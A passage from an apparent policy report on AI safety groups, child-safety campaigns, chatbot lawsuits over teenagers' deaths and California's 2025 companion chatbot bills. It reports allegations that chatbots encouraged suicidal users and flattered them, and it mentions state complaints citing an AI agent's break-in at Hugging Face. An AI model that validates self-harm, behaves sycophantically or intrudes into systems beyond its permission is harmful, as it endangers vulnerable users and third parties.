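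Finally, Leicht argues that teenagers' deaths are the most visible cases of a wider problem, which is that people of all ages will rely on machines that keep getting better at persuading them. A law that makes the visible cases rarer, or only makes them look like somebody else's fault, removes the political pressure to deal with the rest. Leicht would rather have legislators set safety goals and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet them. He warns against rules that assume AI will always come as a text chatbot, and against tests that a company can train its model to pass. He admits that he does not know exactly what the final policy should be.

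The claim that age gates "really work nowhere" is too strong. A gate that some teenagers get around may still stop a 10-year-old, and Leicht doesn't estimate how many children such rules keep out. The point about blame is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on how many children get through. The warning that a narrow law uses up attention is harder to judge. California passed both its companion chatbot law and SB 53, its law on large AI developers, in 2025, and Britain has kept adding to the Online Safety Act. Congress passes far fewer technology laws, so Leicht's warning applies more strongly there.

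Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, told Transformer that he was glad to see legislators take child safety seriously but feared a "patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Companies would have to satisfy conflicting rules, and the laws might miss some risks. Brundage would prefer a federal law that requires the leading companies to be open about their safety and security practices and to submit to audits of how well those practices work, with risks to children handled within that system. He and Leicht both want broad rules, but Brundage's remedy depends on Congress passing a comprehensive law. Congress had failed to do so for years, so parents had little reason to wait for one.

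Some AI safety groups don't want to wait either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of support CHATBOT* (2026), Encode's Sunny Gandhi praises a federal bill on children's chatbots for giving parents "real tools" to protect their children. If Leicht is right, such endorsements help legislators settle for less. They also give Encode a record of supporting what parents want even when the bill contains little for AI safety.

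### Separate laws and the cost of checking ages

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to address AI and children's online safety separately. ITIF's *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* responds to a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released in March 2026. The draft combined a national framework for AI with the Kids Online Safety Act, the repeal of a law that shields websites from liability for what users post, and a ban on AI companions for minors. ITIF supports some parts of the Kids Online Safety Act, including parental controls and more openness about recommendation systems, but it argues that a package this large prevents Congress from debating any of the parts properly.

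The objection is fair when a bill adds old disputes about social media to a law on AI. It is weaker against a bill on chatbots, which are AI systems and often run on the same models that worry AI safety groups. ITIF also opposes much of the substance of these provisions, and moving them to a separate bill would not answer any of its objections. It thinks a duty to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harm is too vague, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would remove useful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. It also says such a duty may violate the First Amendment if it lets the government dictate a service's editorial decisions.

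Age assurance raises the hardest conflict, because a company can't find out which of its users are children without checking the adults as well. ITIF argues that Blackburn's draft would require intrusive checks for every chatbot, including those nobody uses as companions. People might then have to attach their legal identity to conversations about their health or marriage, and some would stop using the tools. But Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids".

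The rules that most clearly serve both causes avoid this conflict, because a company can test a model for sycophancy or let an auditor inspect its records without knowing anyone's age. But rules that apply to users of all ages cannot fully replace age checks, since adults may lawfully use sexual role-play that no company should offer a child. A ban on companions for minors cannot work without age checks, and of these measures it would do the least about catastrophic risk. An AI safety group that helps pass such a ban therefore takes on the privacy dispute and gets very little for its own cause.

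ITIF also objects to the ban because young people use AI companions for schoolwork, emotional support and practising social skills. Schoolwork is a use of general assistants, which shows how much depends on the definition of a companion.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Within AI safety, the question of alliances is tied to a dispute about what to tell the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise against leading with extinction risk. They argue that people push away thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They report that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025.

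They tested this advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so nobody could approve of everything. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which also varied least in their appeal. Messages about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the poor result for existential risk may have more to do with extinction or loss of control than with large disasters in general.

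The method ranks messages against one another, but it cannot show how many people each one would prompt to write to a legislator. A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. A safety group choosing its cause by these results alone would therefore campaign about environmental harm, such as that from data centres. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial did not test companion chatbots for children, so the essay's claim that adding children would raise the score for relationships is only an inference.

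The same essay credits the Seismic Foundation with finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's publications do not support this. Its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries had one round of fieldwork, in June 2025, so it cannot show a trend without an earlier survey for comparison. The foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), mentions no fall. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. Campaigners should not use the 67% and 36% figures.

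There is also little sign that Americans are becoming less worried about AI in general. TechSpot reports a 2026 Pew survey in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found that in 2026, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Neither question was about loss of control, so these surveys don't show how concern about it has changed.

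The case for raising extinction risk is strongest when the audience is small and expert. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. A group that needs committee votes may do better with the extinction argument than one that needs thousands of letters from constituents.

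Some people in AI safety have a deeper objection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that halting the development of superintelligence would give people time to deal with lost jobs or biased systems, but fixing those problems one at a time would not prevent extinction and might draw money and talented people away from work that could. The objection is stronger against remedies that correct a single fault, such as a filter for sexual replies, than against audits and testing, which can reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

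Leading with children also raises a question of honesty. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want everyday concerns to create demand for "structural measures" against AI risks in general. They note that a case as vivid as that of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death led to the lawsuit against OpenAI, makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend using vivid cases to raise AI's political importance. A parents' group that learned of this plan only after the campaign could reasonably conclude that the safety group had used child protection to advance a different cause.

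### Experiments on the distraction claim

Researchers have most directly tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant read either no news items or five about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

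The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential risk, compared with people who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
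| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

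One result, the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, fits the distraction claim, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. The figures that Hoes and Gilardi report imply a margin of error for the third study from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. Still, reading a few headlines is much less exposure than people would get from years of campaigning.

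Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the 2023 reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, responded to the paper by admitting he had been wrong about distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the admission. Narayanan had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that the experiments measured the opinions of individuals, not the coalitions that influence policy, but he thought events had not borne out the fear about coalitions either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

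Other researchers still defend the institutional version of the claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave out documented social and environmental harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions one supposed cause, that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people more worried about extinction.

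The more important question for an alliance built around children is whether campaigns about present harm reduce concern about catastrophe. The LessWrong commenter who argued that the benefits run only one way also pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not settle this, because an effect absent in one direction may exist in the other. If it does, AI safety groups could win many supporters by talking about companion chatbots and find that few of them care about anything else.

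## The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, did more than any advocacy group to make companion chatbots a national issue. In October 2024 she sued the makers of Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Dozens of other people have since sued chatbot companies, and by October 2026 nine states had sued OpenAI. AI safety groups had very little part in these cases. Most of the lawyers who brought the early ones came from the fight against social media companies.

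### What Garcia alleged

Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) in federal court in Orlando against the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that Sewell became dependent on the app within months of downloading it in April 2023, and that he talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to one of the characters, which asked him to come home to it. He died soon afterwards.

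The main legal theory was product liability, the law that lets people sue over a dangerous car or heater. Under strict liability, a seller is liable for a defect even if nobody proves carelessness. Garcia alleged that Character.AI was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She argued that the company could have used a safer design at little or no extra cost. She also alleged that it had failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about, and had deceived users with characters that claimed to be real people.

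Google was a defendant because Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot there. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release that chatbot on safety grounds, then supplied the founders' new company with computing power, and in 2024 made a $2.7 billion deal to license its model and rehire them. Her lawyers cited research by Google's own employees, including the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, to show that Google knew of the danger. *Stochastic Parrots* warned that people read meaning into machine-written text. The case therefore used AI ethics critics' work as evidence, although the critics did not join it.

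### The ruling on speech

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. If the judge had agreed, her claims would have failed no matter how dangerous the app was. Legislators would also have found it harder to regulate what chatbots tell children.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an early order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and it had mainly offered comparisons with video-game characters and with people on social media.

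Conway thought Character.AI had to explain how its chatbot was similar to protected media, not just that it was, and in particular how its output expressed anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Character.AI's output seemed to Conway more like that example, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at this stage. She did not rule that chatbot output has no constitutional protection, and the company could have raised the argument again once both sides had gathered evidence.

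Conway also had to decide whether an app is a product. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, so a claim based only on what a character told Sewell might have failed. She let the product claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design.

| Claim | Decision | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Allowed | Design choices, such as the lack of age checks, made the harmful conversations possible |
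| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia stated that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Deceptive trade practices | Allowed | Garcia gave specific examples of characters posing as real people |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Allowed | Google's internal research could show that it knew the product was defective |
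| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous in the legal sense, and was directed at Sewell, not Garcia |

Design is harder to separate from words in a chatbot than in most apps. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. Sycophancy comes from training, but users see it only in what the chatbot writes, so a company could defend it as expression.

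Free-speech groups opposed Garcia's position on the First Amendment. The digital-rights organisation EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a brief that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of developers and users. They warned that if this output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE argued that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

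Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, took the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. He called the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that after its makers set rough parameters, a chatbot is "on its own". This seems to conflict with what Meetali Jain, director of his co-counsel, the Tech Justice Law Project, said of Character.AI: "the deception is by design". Both can be true if a company designs a product to hold attention without choosing its sentences. But the more deliberately a company trains a chatbot to flatter, the easier it is to argue that someone chose what kind of thing it would say.

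### The settlement

No higher court ruled on the question in Garcia's case. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not public at the time. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case.

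The settlement spared the families a trial, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death. Conway's order remains one trial judge's early view, which other courts may follow or ignore. A trial might also have made public what the company knew. Instead, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The company had stopped open-ended chat for users under 18 the previous autumn, while the suits were pending. The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some effect, although regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company.

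### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine extended the argument from companion apps to ChatGPT, the world's most popular chatbot. They filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their seven claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Their central allegation was that ChatGPT had validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the Raines also alleged OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm.

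On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In its formal answer that November, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, a product that detects a crisis that often and continues the conversation may still have a defective design. A jury would have to decide what a reasonable company would have built.

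Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California on November 6, 2025, and their lawyers asked for one judge to manage all eight cases. According to the papers in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), six of the eight cases and three of the five deaths involved adults. Some of the surviving adults alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. All eight cases involved GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and the lawyers listed "heightened sycophancy" among its defects.

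OpenAI supported the request for a single judge, but the Raines, who had filed more than two months before the others, opposed it. In February 2026 the court approved coordination for twelve cases, including theirs, and paused them all until a judge could take charge, so the Raines' case had to wait for the rest. By then the Tech Justice Law Project no longer represented them. It had helped prepare their original complaint but was now asking for coordination on behalf of other plaintiffs.

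The coordinated litigation, in which Microsoft is now also a defendant, is still at an early stage. In July 2026 lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August and warned that he would restructure it if its members failed to cooperate.

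Discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, may be the most valuable part of these cases for AI safety groups. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees and collect terabytes of records, which could show how OpenAI dealt with sycophancy. But the lawyers also expected protective orders, which can keep such material from the public.

### Who stood behind the families

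Two legal organisations brought the first cases. Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center began in 2021 with suits against social media companies over young people's mental health. The Tech Justice Law Project represents people whom technology products have harmed. They started investigating chatbots together in July 2024 and filed Garcia's suit that October. A year later, they had six cases pending against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project also prepared the Raines' complaint with Edelson PC, a private law firm. Both organisations applied ordinary product law to chatbots, so they did not need a court or a jury to accept any theory about advanced AI.

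The Center for Humane Technology was an expert consultant to the legal teams in Garcia and Raine. It also campaigns about uncontrolled AI models, which makes it the closest link between these cases and wider fears about AI. But the center was not a party to either case and did not represent the families, and the claims did not depend on those fears.

Among the groups that had worked on catastrophic risk, only Encode clearly took part in Garcia's case. On March 31, 2025 it joined two youth organisations, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, in a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders offer a judge their view. Students at a University of Colorado law clinic drafted it. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* summarises its main argument, that a chatbot's output is not speech because no human intends to express anything by it. The groups also asked Conway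 not to decide the question before the parties had gathered facts.

Conway acknowledged the brief and took the more cautious course. In Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression Supporting Mother* (2025), the groups had cited the same opinion by Justice Barrett that she later relied on. This does not prove they influenced her, because Garcia's lawyers also argued that the output was not speech. The brief was useful at an important moment and required little from Encode. The announcement described Encode as a "youth voice" that wanted human-centred AI and American technological leadership. It did not mention catastrophic risk, although Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 a year earlier.

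Other AI safety groups had practical reasons to stay out of the lawsuits. A lawsuit needs an injured client and lawyers who know injury law, and most safety groups had hired researchers and lobbyists. They could still benefit from the result. On negligence, Conway reasoned that a company has a duty when it releases a product with a foreseeable risk it can control, and that reasoning does not depend on the victim's age or the kind of harm. Lawyers could try the same argument after an accident involving a much more powerful system, though they would have to persuade another court to accept it.

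### The complaint about Replika

Encode had already worked with the Tech Justice Law Project, one of Garcia's legal teams. In a January 2025 complaint, the two groups and the Young People's Alliance asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to investigate the maker of the companion app Replika. They accused the company of deceptive marketing aimed at vulnerable people and of designing the app to encourage emotional dependence.

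The complaint was about how a product attracts and keeps users, and it did not rely on anyone having died. Replika is officially for adults only, so the groups were also asking the government to treat dependence on a chatbot as a consumer problem at any age. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and sent questions to seven companies. Replika's maker was not among them, so the inquiry was not a direct response to the complaint. By then the lawsuits, and reports about Meta's chatbots, had given the agency other reasons to act.

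Two months later, the three organisations worked together again on Garcia's case. One represented her, and the other two wrote the supporting brief. This is modest evidence of a lasting relationship, though the partners were legal and youth groups, and the large parents' organisations were not involved.

### Parents as witnesses

On September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raines filed their suit, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Dick Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified, along with a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe and was suing Character.AI over harm to her son. The other witnesses were Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media.

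Torney (2025) argued in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* that voluntary commitments and minor changes would not be enough, and asked for binding rules. When Common Sense Media tested Meta AI with teenage accounts, the chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. The group wanted Meta to switch off its AI companions for everyone under 18.

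Jane Doe told the senators that Character.AI had tried to move her case to private arbitration, where she said its terms would limit what it owed to $100. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. His demand is close to what AI safety groups ask for, although he reached it through his son's death. He also said that adults need protection. This matters for legislation, because a ban on companions for minors would not prevent the death of a 23-year-old after similar conversations.

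How Garcia came to testify helps explain why legislators and campaigners wanted parents as witnesses. The day after she filed her suit, Common Sense Media cited it in a statement as evidence of the harm companion chatbots can do. She set up a foundation to warn families about the technology (ABA Journal, *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*) and supported SB 243, California's companion chatbot bill. By the time of the hearing she had a detailed public record, and she attached papers from her lawsuit to her written testimony (Garcia, 2025).

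A chatbot case also gives a parent unusually direct evidence. Parents who blamed social media often had to show how an algorithm had spread other people's posts, but Garcia could show the senators conversations between her son and a company's own product. She had no stake in a rival company, and neither Republicans nor Democrats could easily dismiss her. The sponsors of SB 1047 had no comparable witness in 2024. Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and a Democratic colleague introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

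This influence has risks for the parents. A mother can describe what happened to her child with an authority no lobbyist has, but her account does not show whether an age check works or what an auditor should measure. The organisations that write the bills decide those details, and a parent's presence can make a weak bill look adequate. Raine's remark about adults shows that parents can also resist limiting their cause to children.

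### The state lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and sought to hold Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Ten days later, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier, making the same seven claims as the Raines had (*Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026).

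On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states filed separately, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share long passages, so the eight suits make nearly the same argument. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the suits as an extension of the states' campaign against social media, which had just produced a large settlement with Meta. The group was much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

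The states' main claim differs from the families'. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the attorneys general chiefly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. This claim partly avoids the hardest problem in a family's suit over a death, which is showing that the chatbot helped cause it. A state can generally win a consumer-protection case by proving that a company misled people. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, including parental controls, and that states should make rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one company.

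The same theory allowed the attorneys general to put criticisms from both causes into one case. In addition to raising suicide, sycophancy and children's data, they accuse OpenAI of testing its models too little before release and of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. AI safety researchers had made both of these criticisms for years. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) highlights the states' allegations about AI agents that commit computer crimes. The complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa made the company's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim.

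None of this required an agreement between parents and AI safety groups, because a state that accuses a company of overstating its safety can cite both a teenager's death and an escaped AI agent as evidence. The families' suits sought compensation and safer products, which was a narrower aim than that of a suit filed in November 2026 to halt new AI models altogether.

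## California's two chatbot bills of 2025

A successful lawsuit can make one company pay for one death, so parents and campaigners asked the state legislature for rules covering every companion chatbot in California. It passed two bills in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the weaker of the two, and vetoed AB 1064. He also signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Most AI safety groups stayed out of California's chatbot debate that year, and more child-protection groups publicly supported SB 53 than AI safety groups supported AB 1064. This does not fit the suspicion that safety groups were exploiting children's deaths.

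### What each bill required

Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243 to cover users of all ages, with added duties towards minors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, to cover only people under 18, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. The table compares SB 243 as enacted with the last version of AB 1064. Its sources are the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) for SB 243 and *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in the online archive of AI laws AGORA, for AB 1064.

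| | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs, with some exemptions | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters |
| Main duty | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | Offer no companion to a child unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms |
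| Notices | Tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; remind known minors every three hours and suggest a break | None |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against showing minors sexual images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct | No erotic or sexually explicit interactions with a child |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the company knows are minors | The same until 2027, then anyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult |
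| Reports | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Who could sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general, for $25,000 per violation; a harmed child or the child's parent, for actual and punitive damages |

SB 243 mostly regulates what a company does around a conversation, such as showing notices and referring users to crisis lines, while AB 1064 would have regulated what the chatbot could say to a child. The difference is clearest for sexual content, where SB 243 covers images and directly urging a child to engage in sexual conduct, so a chatbot that describes sex to a 13-year-old in a role-play might not break it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a follow-up bill would replace "visual" in SB 243 with broader wording.

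Before California acted, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a companion chatbot law in May 2025 as part of the state budget. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the law requires a safety protocol for conversations about suicide and notices that the user is talking to AI, and that children's advocates considered it more protective than SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 243 as the first companion chatbot law with protections specifically for minors. AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's law, to keep the states' rules uniform, and its age rule from SB 976, a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds. SB 976 was a risky model because a court had already blocked it.

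### The "not foreseeably capable" test

AB 1064 would have kept a companion chatbot away from children if the company could foresee that it was capable of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
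- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires above factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other harms

A companion app that remembers a 14-year-old's friends, asks how she is feeling and talks with her about her family would meet all three parts of the definition. If the company ran 10,000 long test conversations before release, with adults posing as teenagers, and the chatbot praised the user for skipping meals in four of them, the app would fail. The company would then know that the chatbot could encourage disordered eating, and AB 1064 set no rate below which such replies were acceptable. The app would fail even if no real child had received one. At the same rate, a million similar conversations a day with children would produce about 400 of these replies.

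If the company then added a second program to check every reply before a child saw it, limited the length of conversations and repeated the tests for all the listed harms without a failure, it would have a good case that the app passed. If a teenager later got round the checks with a trick nobody had tried, the company could argue that the failure was not foreseeable. A court would have had to decide how much testing was enough, because the bill named no standard test. A homework helper that carried nothing over from one session to the next would have fallen outside the bill.

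The bill's opening findings would have made this defence harder for apps that let children chat without limit. They state that safeguards weaken in long conversations and that companies have confirmed this, so a company could hardly claim that it hadn't expected a failure in the fifth hour of a chat.

Opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), thought that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the bill's standard. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists their examples. A chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a child without knowing the child had an eating disorder. A seven-year-old might ask whether Santa is real, or a child might ask whether a sick parent will die. The weight-loss example is the weakest because sensible advice on food does not encourage an eating disorder, although a company might fear how a jury would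 see that advice after a death. The Santa example shows a drafting flaw. The bill prohibited putting a child's beliefs above accuracy *or* safety, so a kind but untrue answer could have counted as a violation even when nobody was at risk.

The rule on validation was also the part of AB 1064 closest to AI safety research, because it would have made sycophancy a legal reason to keep a product from children.

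### What the amendments removed

Both bills originally included more oversight than their final versions. The spring version of AB 1064 would have created a nine-member standards board to write rules for AI products that affect children. Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, says that the original also included risk assessments, audits before and after release, and incident reports, and that dropping these cut the projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. In July, the bill still covered systems that score children's behaviour or read their emotions, and it protected whistleblowers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Bauer-Kahan gave up those provisions on September 5.

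SB 243 shrank in a different way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July. By the time of the final vote, it had changed in four important respects:

- Companies no longer had to submit to regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results.
- They no longer had to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other tactics that encourage more use.
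- The regular reminder that a chatbot is not human went only to known minors instead of to everyone.
- The yearly reports would count referrals to crisis services, but no longer how often a chatbot itself had brought up suicide.

The bill gained its rules on sexual content for minors during this period, but Tech Oversight California withdrew its support on September 7. In *SB 243*, the group's letter to Padilla, Haworth (2025) complained about the loss of the audits, the delay in reporting until 2027 and the new exemptions for video games and smart speakers. She also objected that the protections for children would apply only when a company had "actual knowledge" of a user's age, which companies could easily avoid having. She warned of a "false sense of protection", almost the phrase Newsom had used when he vetoed SB 1047.

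Common Sense Media, which had endorsed SB 243 on the day Padilla introduced it, also withdrew its support. So did Mothers Against Media Addiction and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which told legislators that the bill might mislead parents into thinking their children were safe. The paediatricians wanted the audits back. But they continued to support AB 1064, which had lost its audits too, so audits alone cannot explain the split. AB 1064 still required companies to offer children only chatbots that met a safety standard. These groups also gave up little by abandoning SB 243, because a stronger bill was available.

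In Governing's *California Lawmakers Aim to Protect Kids From AI Chatbots*, Padilla defended the compromises. He wished everything in his first draft had survived, but pointed out that California had no rules for these products and that his could take effect in January.

Megan Garcia continued to support Padilla. She had called for the bill at a press conference with him and testified for it at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. When Newsom signed it, she welcomed a law that requires companies to protect users who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The amendments had kept this duty and the right to sue, both of which were directly relevant to what had happened to her son. An organisation that planned to monitor the industry for years had more reason to care about audits and reports.

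Garcia also said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. The law only requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing such content, and does not guarantee that the protocol will always work. Adam Raine's parents focused on the other bill. A week before the deadline, they and 153 other bereaved parents urged Newsom to sign legislation that included AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025). The two families were not opponents, since Newsom could sign both bills, and Padilla and Bauer-Kahan each supported the other's.

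### The signature and the veto

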